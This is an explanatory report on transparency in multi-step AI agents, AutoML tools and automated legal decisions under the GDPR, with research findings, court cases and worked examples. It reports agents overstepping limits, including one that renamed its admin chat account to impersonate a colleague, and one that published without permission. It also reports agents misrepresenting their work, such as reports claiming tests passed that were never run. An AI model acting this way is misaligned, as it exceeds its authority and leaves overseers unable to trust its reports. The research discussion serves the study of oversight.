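When steps share a source of error, fewer runs fail, but the failures are harder to catch. In the extreme case, all 12 steps rely on one document that is wrong 2% of the time. The run is then right 98% of the time, instead of the 78% expected if the steps erred independently. When it fails, however, all 12 steps are wrong in the same way and agree with each other. A check that relies on the same document will catch none of these mistakes, instead of half.

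An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total. They then inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more false totals the record contained, the more mistakes the models made afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

A system can carry an early mistake forward even if it makes no others. If it opens the wrong file in step 1 of 12, the result will be wrong even if it performs the other 11 steps perfectly. High confidence at each step therefore doesn't justify confidence in the result. When Lin and colleagues tested agents on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

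### Mistakes that start early

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that contributed to each failure. The mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. In a 12-step pipeline, a mistake at step 2 or 3 would become visible about eight steps later.

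In 72% of the runs, information available to the system contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. "I am waiting for a reply" accurately explains the last step, but a useful explanation would have to include the renamed account and the message to the wrong person.

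In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Asking an agent to explain such an answer would be pointless, and only a record of the whole system would show what had happened.

The content-filter count comes from a simple text search, but an AI model, Claude, did the rest of the classification. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain early mistakes or ignored evidence.

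### Automated machine learning

Data scientists faced a similar problem before AI agents were common. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds prediction models with little human work. It can clean the data, do feature engineering (turning raw columns into more useful quantities, such as debt as a share of income), choose a type of model and tune its settings.

An AutoML system produces a pipeline, and the model is only one component of it. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, note that explaining one model is already hard, and that an AutoML system can produce hundreds in a single process. The steps before the model also need explaining. For example, if a pipeline fills every blank in the income column with a zero, an explanation that covers only the model's prediction will give low income as a reason, without showing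 that the income was missing.

Wang, Liao and colleagues surveyed 217 people at a large IT company who had worked on data science projects. For each stage of a project, they asked how much automation people wanted and how important it would be to know what the system can do, how it works, why it gave an output, what would have changed that output, and how confident it is. People generally rated confidence the most important, followed by how the system works and why it gave its output.

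Survey respondents wanted the most explanation for feature engineering and model deployment, the same stages where they wanted the most automation. On average across the stages, only 14% wanted full automation. The overlap between the two preferences is some evidence that people want more explanation when they hand over more work. But the stages also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, which could make people want more of both. Only 75 people completed the whole survey, and it recorded what they wanted, not what helped them.

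In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tried adding some of the missing information. They first had four graduate students use four commercial AutoML tools while thinking aloud. All four students had trouble understanding what the tools were doing, and one said, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

Next, 20 students looked at screenshots from one tool that had built models for approving loans. Each student saw the standard version and another version, which added charts of the data for half of them and a diagram of the feature engineering process for the other half.

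| | Standard version | With either addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Felt understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The charts and the diagram of how the tool had engineered the features raised trust about equally. The same students then ranked 27 pieces of information by how much each mattered for trust. Measures of the model's performance came first and second, and how the tool had prepared the raw data came third. How it had engineered the features came 25th, even though the diagram of this had raised their trust.

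People may therefore be poor judges of what makes them trust a system, or almost any extra detail may reassure them. The second possibility is worrying because trust might have risen just as much for a faulty pipeline, such as one that filled in missing incomes with zeros. Drozdal and colleagues did not test whether the students could tell a good pipeline from a faulty one.

The AutoML tools in these studies worked through a known series of stages, so designers could prepare a chart or diagram for each one. An AI agent can now do the same job by writing and running its own code, choosing as it goes which data to drop and which models to try. Because designers don't know these steps in advance, they cannot prepare a chart for each one. Users mostly have to rely on the trace (the recorded sequence of steps) or on the agent's own report.

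### Three kinds of explanation for agents

In their position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (May 2026), Jang and Sundar argue that agents reduce the need for routine conversation but increase the need for explanation. They propose three kinds of explanation, each meant to address a different risk.

Action-process explanations cover what the system did, in what order, with which tools, and why. They also name the sub-agent that carried out each step and its role, such as gathering information or publishing. Without this, users may not know whether a result came from the main agent, a sub-agent or an outside source, and so can't tell where to look when it is wrong. The role labels are meant to help users decide what to check. For instance, they might want to check the sources if a step involved gathering information.

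Uncertainty explanations cover what information the system lacks, what it has assumed and where its output is most likely to be wrong. They address the problem of early assumptions, where a plausible guess at one step can look like an established fact a few steps later.

Coordination explanations cover how the system divided the work, whether the sub-agents worked independently and how they settled disagreements. People may give a result too much credit because several agents agreed on it, which Jang and Sundar call the consensus heuristic. People may also trust a sub-agent because the system presents it as a specialist (the authority heuristic), although the "legal expert" and the "finance expert" may be the same model with different instructions.

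Separating these makes sense because a complete list of steps can still leave the user with the wrong impression. A trace might show that two agents confirmed a date without making it obvious that they had read the same document. But as a system explains more, people will read less of it. Jang and Sundar themselves complain that ChatGPT's agent mode shows too many steps to review, and suggest letting users choose which explanations they see.

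The paper contains no experiment, and it ends by calling for user studies. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

### Finding a mistake in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. They had a text trace, summaries and screenshots, but ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this.

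Participants found the trace long and repetitive. An agent's own report is much shorter, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

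A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so some omission is necessary. What the report omits or gets wrong matters more. When agents departed from their original plan, their reports tended to describe a sequence of actions closer to the plan than to what they had done. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed that the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Such reports can mislead even when the agent has no false belief about its reasons, because they misstate what it did.

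In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not live in the state. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. Participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did worst because a reasonable-looking process often led people to accept a wrong answer.

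The third study added the list to the full trace, with links between the two, and compared this with the trace alone.

| | Trace alone | Trace with linked list |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when people found an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the list, but the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 participants. The rise in misplaced confidence is more troubling. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong, and the researchers suspect the ticks reassured people.

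*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found better results with a different design. It compared a coding agent's ordinary logs with a visual version of the agent's trace. With the visual version, people were faster and more accurate at answering questions about what had happened, where the errors were and what had caused them. However, asking people where an error is prompts them to look for one, and a user who has just received a finished report has no such prompt.

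Using another AI system to look for errors doesn't remove the problem. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge the individual steps of an agent's run. The models were worse at judging steps on the longest runs, and their ability to find the first error fell even more.

### When several agents agree

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three will be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³). A unanimous answer is therefore right about 93% of the time (34.3/37). If all three repeat what they found on the same web page, they will always be unanimous but still right only 70% of the time, and the user will see the same agreement as when the agents work independently.

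In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a developer describes giving the same prompt to two different agents and being more confident when their answers are similar. Agreement is a sensible check if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence if they search the same sources or learned from similar data.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to agreement among AI advisers. In their experiments, 348 participants predicted things such as a person's income or whether two people would want another date, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right exactly 70% of the time. Small panels made people more accurate than a single adviser did, but larger ones brought no further gain. People relied too much on the advisers when they largely agreed. One dissenting adviser reduced the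 pressure to go along with the majority, while widespread disagreement confused people.

So agreement among the advisers does contain information, but people give it too much weight. The advisers in this experiment were similar models built from the same data, so they were probably less independent than the calculation above assumes.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed their opinions with three agents in a group chat. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them. When only one agent disagreed at first and the other two later joined it, people's confidence rose more slowly but stayed high. Lee and Lee think that agents joining in over time can feel like growing evidence even if nobody has added any. Some participants instead suspected that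 the agents were working together to pressure them, and kept their original opinion.

The reported results show that people pay attention to whether the agents seem independent, and a coordination explanation should make clear whether they are. The results concern changes in opinion and confidence, so they don't show whether people's views became more accurate.

Lee and Lee suggest showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and pointing out when they reuse the same evidence. Neither experiment tested this. A good test would vary both whether the agents were independent and whether people were told so. The explanation would work if it made people rely less on agents that shared a source without making them distrust agents that had worked separately.

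### A product launch

Jang and Sundar use the example of a company that asks an agent to "handle our product launch communications". In the fictional version below, the product is a bicycle light, and a main agent has three sub-agents to research, write and check. A real trace would be far longer and would include the text of every page and file.

| Step | Agent | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main | Received goal; created four subtasks |
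| 2 | Main | Searched shared drive for "launch brief"; found brief_v2 and brief_v3; opened brief_v2 |
| 3 | Main | Saved note: launch 3 March, price $39 |
| 4 | Research | Searched web for "bike light reviews"; opened 6 of 48 results |
| 5 | Research | Opened rival's price page; page did not load; read search preview |
| 6 | Research | Saved note: "cheapest light in its class" |
| 7 | Writing | Read both notes; drafted press release |
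| 8 | Checking | Compared draft with brief_v2; date and price match |
| 9 | Writing | Shortened headline; saved final version |
| 10 | Main | Opened press list; selected 40 of 112 contacts |
| 11 | Main | Emailed press release to 40 contacts |
| 12 | Main | Published press release on website; marked goal complete |

The company had moved the launch to 17 March, and the new date was in brief_v3, so the mistake is at step 2. It then passes through the saved note and the press release to the journalists and the website. The table contains the evidence, but nothing in it stands out as wrong, and step 8 even looks like a confirmation. The agent might truthfully report "Press release checked and sent to 40 journalists".

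A short account for the communications manager could look like this:

> The agent took the goal to mean announcing the light to the press and the public on 3 March, and assumed that it could send and publish the announcement without asking you. It researched competing lights, wrote and checked a press release, emailed it to 40 journalists and put it on the website. The date and price come from brief_v2, and the comparison with other lights comes from six reviews and a search preview of one rival's price. The date and price may be outdated, because the agent found a file called brief_v3 but did not open it. The checking agent compared the press release with brief_v2, so its approval does not show that they are current. The claim that this is the cheapest light in its class is also unconfirmed, because the rival's price page did not load. You could have stepped in after step 9, when the press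 release was ready and nobody outside the company had seen it. You can still correct the website, but you cannot recall the emails.

The first paragraph matters because the instruction never included permission to publish, and someone who disagrees with that interpretation may not need to read further. The second paragraph is an action-process explanation, the third is mainly about uncertainty, and the fourth is about coordination.

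The account leaves out some details, such as that the agent chose the 40 journalists from a list of 112. That could matter too, for instance if the agent left out the company's most important contact. But the account gives the manager two things to check quickly. Opening brief_v3 takes a few seconds and would reveal the wrong date.

Software could take some of this, such as which files the agent found but did not open, directly from the trace instead of relying on the agent's memory. Deciding which unopened file is worth mentioning takes more judgement. An account that left out brief_v3 would have been just as tidy, and the manager would probably have trusted the wrong date more than with no account at all.

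## What must be explained when software alone decides about a person?

People need to know that software made the decision, which facts about them it used and how those facts led to the result. They also need a way to get mistakes corrected. Unlike the manager of the product launch, they usually can't open a trace, so they depend on what the law requires an organisation to tell them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires most of this, but a wrong decision can stand even when the explanation meets the legal standard.

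### Uber's deactivated drivers

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The AP's statement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), describes software that tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. If the software flagged possible fraud, or the ratings were too low, it deactivated the driver's account without anyone assessing the case first. The driver could not earn money through Uber until the account was active again.

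Uber temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud and could permanently deactivate them for persistently low ratings. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, one sign of fraud was a detour that seemed unnecessary and raised the fare. Such software might also flag a driver who was avoiding a closed road. The driver could easily explain this, but only after learning that the detour was the reason for the deactivation.

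The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber broke the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and did not tell drivers enough about these decisions. This lack of information makes the breach harder to challenge, because drivers who don't know that software deactivated them have no particular reason to ask for a person to look at the case.

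Uber has appealed the decision. AJC's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber also points to its human reviews and appeals process for drivers. Paganini notes that it matters whether these protections already existed during the years in question.

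Part of the dispute is factual. Uber told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, but the AP found that software sometimes deactivated drivers permanently. France's data protection authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income to temporary suspensions.

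No court has made a final ruling on Uber's fine yet, and it may be overturned. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is under challenge.

### When does software decide alone?

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example of a significant effect. Losing access to one's income through Uber also qualifies as a significant effect.

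"Solely" is the hardest condition to apply. If any human involvement were enough, a company could avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". European data protection authorities closed this loophole in 2017 with guidelines that require meaningful involvement, "not a token review". In a 2025 draft, the AP argued that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

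In the loan example, the law therefore clearly applies to the software that refuses applicants and sends the letters itself, and clearly does not apply to the software that only collects the file. In the cases in between, whether the law applies depends on what the employee does. An employee who confirms forty recommendations without opening a document may not be doing anything that counts as a human decision, but the applicant, who sees only a letter with a name on it, would struggle to prove this.

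Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

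Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about decisions made by software alone without being asked, and Article 15 lets people ask. In each case, the person must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The GDPR does not define the quoted phrase, and most of the litigation about explanations has been about what it means.

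Explanations are also harder to get when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank that refuses a loan may not know how SCHUFA calculated the applicant's score, while SCHUFA can reply that it didn't refuse the loan. The applicant could then go back and forth between two companies, neither of which would have to explain the refusal.

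The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a credit agency's clients give the score a "determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that they did. The CJEU relied on that court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023).

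Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how much it influences the outcome, not on which company sends the letter. This suits automated pipelines, where a step long before the last one may settle the outcome. Oddly, it also means that the same agency score could be a decision when one bank uses it and background information when another does, depending on how much each bank relies on it.

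### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK asked how the company had reached this result. It replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this answer did not let her understand how her score had come about.

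The information also seemed to be false. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the score and other details given to CK showed very good credit standing, although the profiling had led to the opposite conclusion. Even an explanation she could understand would not have helped her if it described a different calculation from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court proposed that CK should get the data about her that went into the calculation, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate.

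The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not use either.

To reach this standard, the judges compared the regulation's language versions. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is intelligible. The court treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation has to be relevant and useful as well as understandable.

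The judges also reasoned that the explanation should help people use their right to give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. An explanation that taught someone about credit scoring in general but left them unable to dispute their own score would not serve that purpose.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could also be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

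Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

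This arrangement could also help with faithfulness, because a court that has both the company's account and its real calculation can compare them, which CK could not do. The word "actually" in the standard also matters for faithfulness because it rules out a neat account of a procedure that the company did not follow.

In the title of a blog post, Metikoš (2025) called the ruling a "Pyrrhic victory" for contesting AI. One reason to doubt its success is that a concise explanation omits detail by design, and the mistake may be in the omitted detail. The expert's list would have been much easier to check for mistakes, although it would have been far harder to read.

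National courts and authorities are now working out the details. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information. PPC Land reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes draft guidelines that the AP published in April 2026. They cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, and the boundary between explaining a system in general and explaining one decision.

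A general explanation might tell a loan applicant that the lender considers income, debts and payment history. This would be accurate, but every applicant would get the same explanation, so it could not help anyone find a mistake in their own file.

### Other laws, and what is in force

Countries differ in whether they prohibit automated decisions or allow them with safeguards, and in how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

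| Law | Decisions it covers | What the affected person gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the logic; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Depends on rules for high-risk AI that the EU has partly postponed |
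| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, and made without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Significant, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Advance notice, information about the logic and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
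| Australia's amended Privacy Act | Significant, where a computer program makes the decision or contributes substantially and directly | A general description in the organisation's privacy policy | Applies from 10 December 2026 |

The AI Act's right to an explanation fills a gap in the GDPR. It applies to decisions that a person makes based on the output of a high-risk system. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so a loan applicant would not have to prove that a bank employee's review was token. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it might not include every piece of data the system used.

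It is less clear when people can rely on this right. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that certain organisations must carry out a test before using high-risk AI, but only from December 2027. Article 86 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

The UK now allows software alone to make significant decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved, whereas the EU rule makes such decisions unlawful unless an exception applies. Someone refused a loan may notice little difference, since they can ask for a person to review the decision under either rule. The change matters more to a company in Uber's position, which could defend automatic suspensions by showing that its safeguards worked, without first having to show that an exception applied.

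The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that the proposal would let a company decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. Such a text would have changed the legal analysis of Uber's deactivations.

Australia's rule does the least for an individual. Under it, people can learn that a lender uses software and what kinds of information the software takes into account, but not why the lender refused them. A law that Colorado passed in 2024, and postponed before it took effect, was meant to address errors in individual cases. In its original form, it required companies to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, name the sources of the data, and let the person correct mistakes and appeal.

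Some laws address particular kinds of work. The EU's Platform Work Directive explicitly limits automated deactivation, as IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points out, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Drivers like those who complained about Uber should therefore have a more specific rule to rely on if their country met the deadline.

### A score of 560

Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and its software refuses an applicant who scores 560. Her credit file shows that she missed a phone bill. In fact she paid on time, and the phone company recorded the payment wrongly. The software uses a simple formula:

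score = 505 + 0.05*I* + 15*Y* − 2*D* − 70*M*

Here *I* is her monthly income in euros, *Y* is the number of years at her address, *D* is the percentage of her income that goes on debts, and *M* is the number of missed payments on file. She earns €2,400, has lived at her address for three years and spends 20% of her income on debts. With one missed payment on file, her score is

505 + 120 + 45 − 40 − 70 = 560

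Without the false entry, she would have scored 630 and got the loan. The lender could explain the refusal in three ways.

| Explanation | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the data used, with her values | Her file contains a missed payment | Whether it affected the decision |
| The full formula | Each missed payment costs 70 points | What the file contains about her |
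| "With no missed payment on file, you would have scored 630 and been approved" | Her file contains a missed payment, and it decided the result | Who reported it, and whether other entries are wrong |

Although the formula is the most complete description of the software, it is the least useful to her. Even if she had the list and did the sum herself, she would get 560, which would confirm that the lender had calculated correctly and might persuade her that the refusal was right.

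The list lets her find the error if it contains her actual values. A statement like "We considered your payment history" would not be enough. A real credit file can be much longer than four entries, and she might miss one false line among two hundred. The GDPR already entitles her to a copy of her data, whether or not the decision was automated, but the copy doesn't show her where to look.

The third explanation does tell her where to look, and it shows that a correction would change the outcome. It works so well only because the lender chose the right counterfactual. These statements are equally true:

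- With a monthly income of €3,200, you would have been approved.
- With no debts, you would have been approved.
- After three more years at your address, you would have been approved.

Each change adds at least the 40 points she needs. If the lender mentions only her income, its explanation is faithful and of the kind the CJEU suggested. She will probably conclude that she has to earn a third more, and the false entry will stay on her file, where the next lender can find it.

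Lenders might well leave out the missed payment to be helpful, since many people want to know what they can do differently and nobody can go back and pay an old bill on time. But software that suggests only changes within a person's power would omit the one entry that this applicant should dispute. Applicants need a different explanation to challenge a past decision than to improve a future application.

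A better explanation combines the list and the counterfactual:

> Your file shows one missed payment, which your phone company reported in March. It lowered your score by 70 points. Without it, you would have scored 630, and we would have approved your application. If the entry is wrong, you can send us proof of payment, and a member of staff will review the decision.

The explanation is short enough to meet the court's standard. It names the source, so she knows whom to ask for a correction, and it shows that a correction is worth the effort. If the missed payment had lowered her score by only 10 points, she would know that correcting it would not get her this loan.

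### Why a correct explanation can't reveal a wrong decision

Many technical explanations list how much each fact contributed to a result. For a formula like this one, a common method compares the applicant with an average applicant. The contribution of each fact is

contribution = weight × (her value − average value)

Suppose average applicants earn €2,600, have lived at their address for five years, spend 25% of their income on debts and have 0.1 missed payments on file. Their average score is 653. The applicant's income contributes −10 points, her time at her address −30, her debts +10 and the missed payment −63. These contributions add up to −93, the difference between her score of 560 and the average of 653.

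The method correctly identifies the missed payment on her file as the main reason for the refusal. But she never missed that payment, and the method does not detect the error because it uses the same file as the software that refused her.

Suppose a second applicant has an identical file but really did miss a payment. Both applicants get the same score and the same list of contributions, but only the second refusal was based on true facts and followed the lender's rules. No method that uses only the model and the recorded data can tell the two cases apart.

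To find this kind of error, someone has to compare the file with what actually happened. The affected person can often do this best, because she knows whether she paid the bill, just as the Uber driver knows whether the road was closed. Supervisors may know the software better, but they are usually less able to find the error because they have only the same file to go on.

Finding an error in the software requires different evidence. Suppose the lender meant to deduct 7 points for a missed payment, but a programmer typed 70. Her data would all be correct, and the explanation would accurately show a deduction of 70 points. Only someone who knew the intended rule could see that the deduction was wrong.

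Unequal treatment is harder still to detect from one case. If a formula penalises people in certain neighbourhoods, an applicant can see that her address lowered her score, but not whether people with similar finances elsewhere did better. The expert in CK's case proposed providing a year's worth of other people's scores to allow such comparisons. The company can't simply hand over other people's data, so an authority or court will often have to make the comparison.

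The court's suggestion about counterfactuals therefore helps with errors that the person can recognise. For other errors, organisations need audits of their rules and data, which don't depend on anyone filing a complaint.

### From an explanation to a correction

Even a good explanation helps only if the person who receives it knows what to do with it. A survey that the AP published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch respondents did not know about their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). These people may never ask for a review, however clear the reasons for a decision are. Stating the right beside the decision in the letter can fix this more easily than a public campaign can.

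Enforcing the right to an explanation can take years. The Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The Vienna authority that was to enforce the ruling then rejected her application, holding that the company had already given her enough information, although it had provided nothing new. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling. The contract at stake was for €10 a month, and few people would pursue such a case for their own benefit.

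The Uber drivers did better by acting together. The Swiss group PersonalData.io first helped French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, as Sterling reports. In 2020 a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 drivers. Comparing cases can help a group tell a mistake from a policy, which a single driver can't do from one suspension. But the drivers waited six years for a decision, and a fine goes to the state. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

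The review can also fail. If the applicant objects to her score and a staff member opens the same credit file, they will see the same missed payment and probably confirm the refusal. For the review to be useful, the reviewer needs to look at her proof of payment or call the phone company, and needs the power to reverse the decision. The right to "express his or her point of view" matters because it lets her provide information that the software never had.

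The lender also has to correct the file, or the next automated decision will repeat the mistake. The GDPR gives people a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. Three companies may be involved here: the phone company that reported the missed payment, the agency that stored it and the lender that acted on it. If the explanation mentions only the lender's score, the applicant has to find the other two companies herself.

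### If explanations make people less likely to appeal

An explanation may also affect whether people want to challenge a decision. In a 2026 study at University College Dublin, explanations raised people's trust in AI-assisted rulings and lowered their wish to appeal.

Many unfavourable decisions are correct, and people who understand the reasons for them can avoid the cost and worry of a hopeless appeal. Reviewers would then have more time for the remaining cases. People may also reasonably feel that an organisation treats them with more respect when it gives its reasons, even if they still dislike the result.

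But an explanation could have the same effect by making a wrong decision sound convincing. People who receive a clear letter with a precise score may assume somebody has checked it.

The number of appeals can't settle the matter. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, 30% of both the wrongly and the rightly refused appeal.

| | Appeals from 900 people rightly refused | Appeals from 100 people wrongly refused | Total |
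|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Explanation that shows the data and their effect | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Explanation that is merely persuasive | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both explanations cut the number of appeals by two-thirds, and a survey might find that both raised average trust. But the first nearly doubled the number of wrongly refused people who appealed, while the second cut it by two-thirds. A lender that looked only at the number of appeals would see no difference between the explanations, and might prefer the second because it led to fewer successful appeals.

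Counting acceptances is misleading for supervisors too, but supervisors see many cases and may learn from their mistakes. Someone refused a loan usually sees only their own case, and if they wrongly accept the refusal, nobody may ever find out.

To find out whether a legal explanation works, researchers would have to vary the decision as well as the explanation. They could give some participants a correct decision about a file they know well, and others a decision based on a planted error, such as one about a payment they know they made. A successful explanation would lead more people to appeal the wrong decisions and fewer to appeal the correct ones. Greater trust would be welcome among participants who received a correct decision, but a warning sign among those who received a wrong one.

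## Who should be shown which parts of the process, and when?

People should see the parts of a process that they can act on, while there is still time to act. Supervisors mostly need the data behind a recommendation and some warning of what the system will do next. Users who delegate tasks to an agent need to know what it assumed and which of its steps they can't undo. Someone who was refused a loan needs to see the facts in their file and to reach a person who can change the decision. Details of the model are often more useful to developers and auditors than to any of these groups.

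### What the builders of AI systems ask for

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems of several AI agents and used them at work. The interviewees meant different things by transparency depending on whom they had in mind.

They wanted developers to see internal detail. One wanted to know at every moment what each agent knew, because a mistake in that knowledge could affect the decision. Another wanted a log of what the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked and why, and how they had interacted. They mostly wanted users to see the system's limits and evidence that it works. One pointed out that companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it can't, and another expected a user's first demand to be "prove it". Some also thought of auditors, who need to trace which data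 a system used.

Transparency matters for long-term trust, but companies considering a highly automated AI system first want to know that it works. They may ask for transparency only once they depend on the system. By then, a company that kept no record of its agents' first year can't produce one, so recording has to start early even if hardly anyone looks at the records.

The interviews are better evidence about developers than about users, because the participants knew their own needs as builders but had to guess at those of less technical people. A simple, reassuring summary also suits a company that wants people to trust its product.

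### Eight parts of the process

The table shows what each group could do with eight parts of a process. Parts marked "on request" can be left out until somebody asks for them, while the others should appear unprompted. Nobody has tested all of these disclosures together, so the entries are based partly on experiments and partly on what each person can do.

| Part of the process | Supervisor | Delegating user | Affected person |
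|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Compare it with the documents before confirming | Spot a wrong, outdated or missing source | Spot a false entry about themselves |
| Rules or model | Learn in training where it is likely to fail | Rarely useful; on request | See the rule that decided their case, while an authority or court examines the rest |
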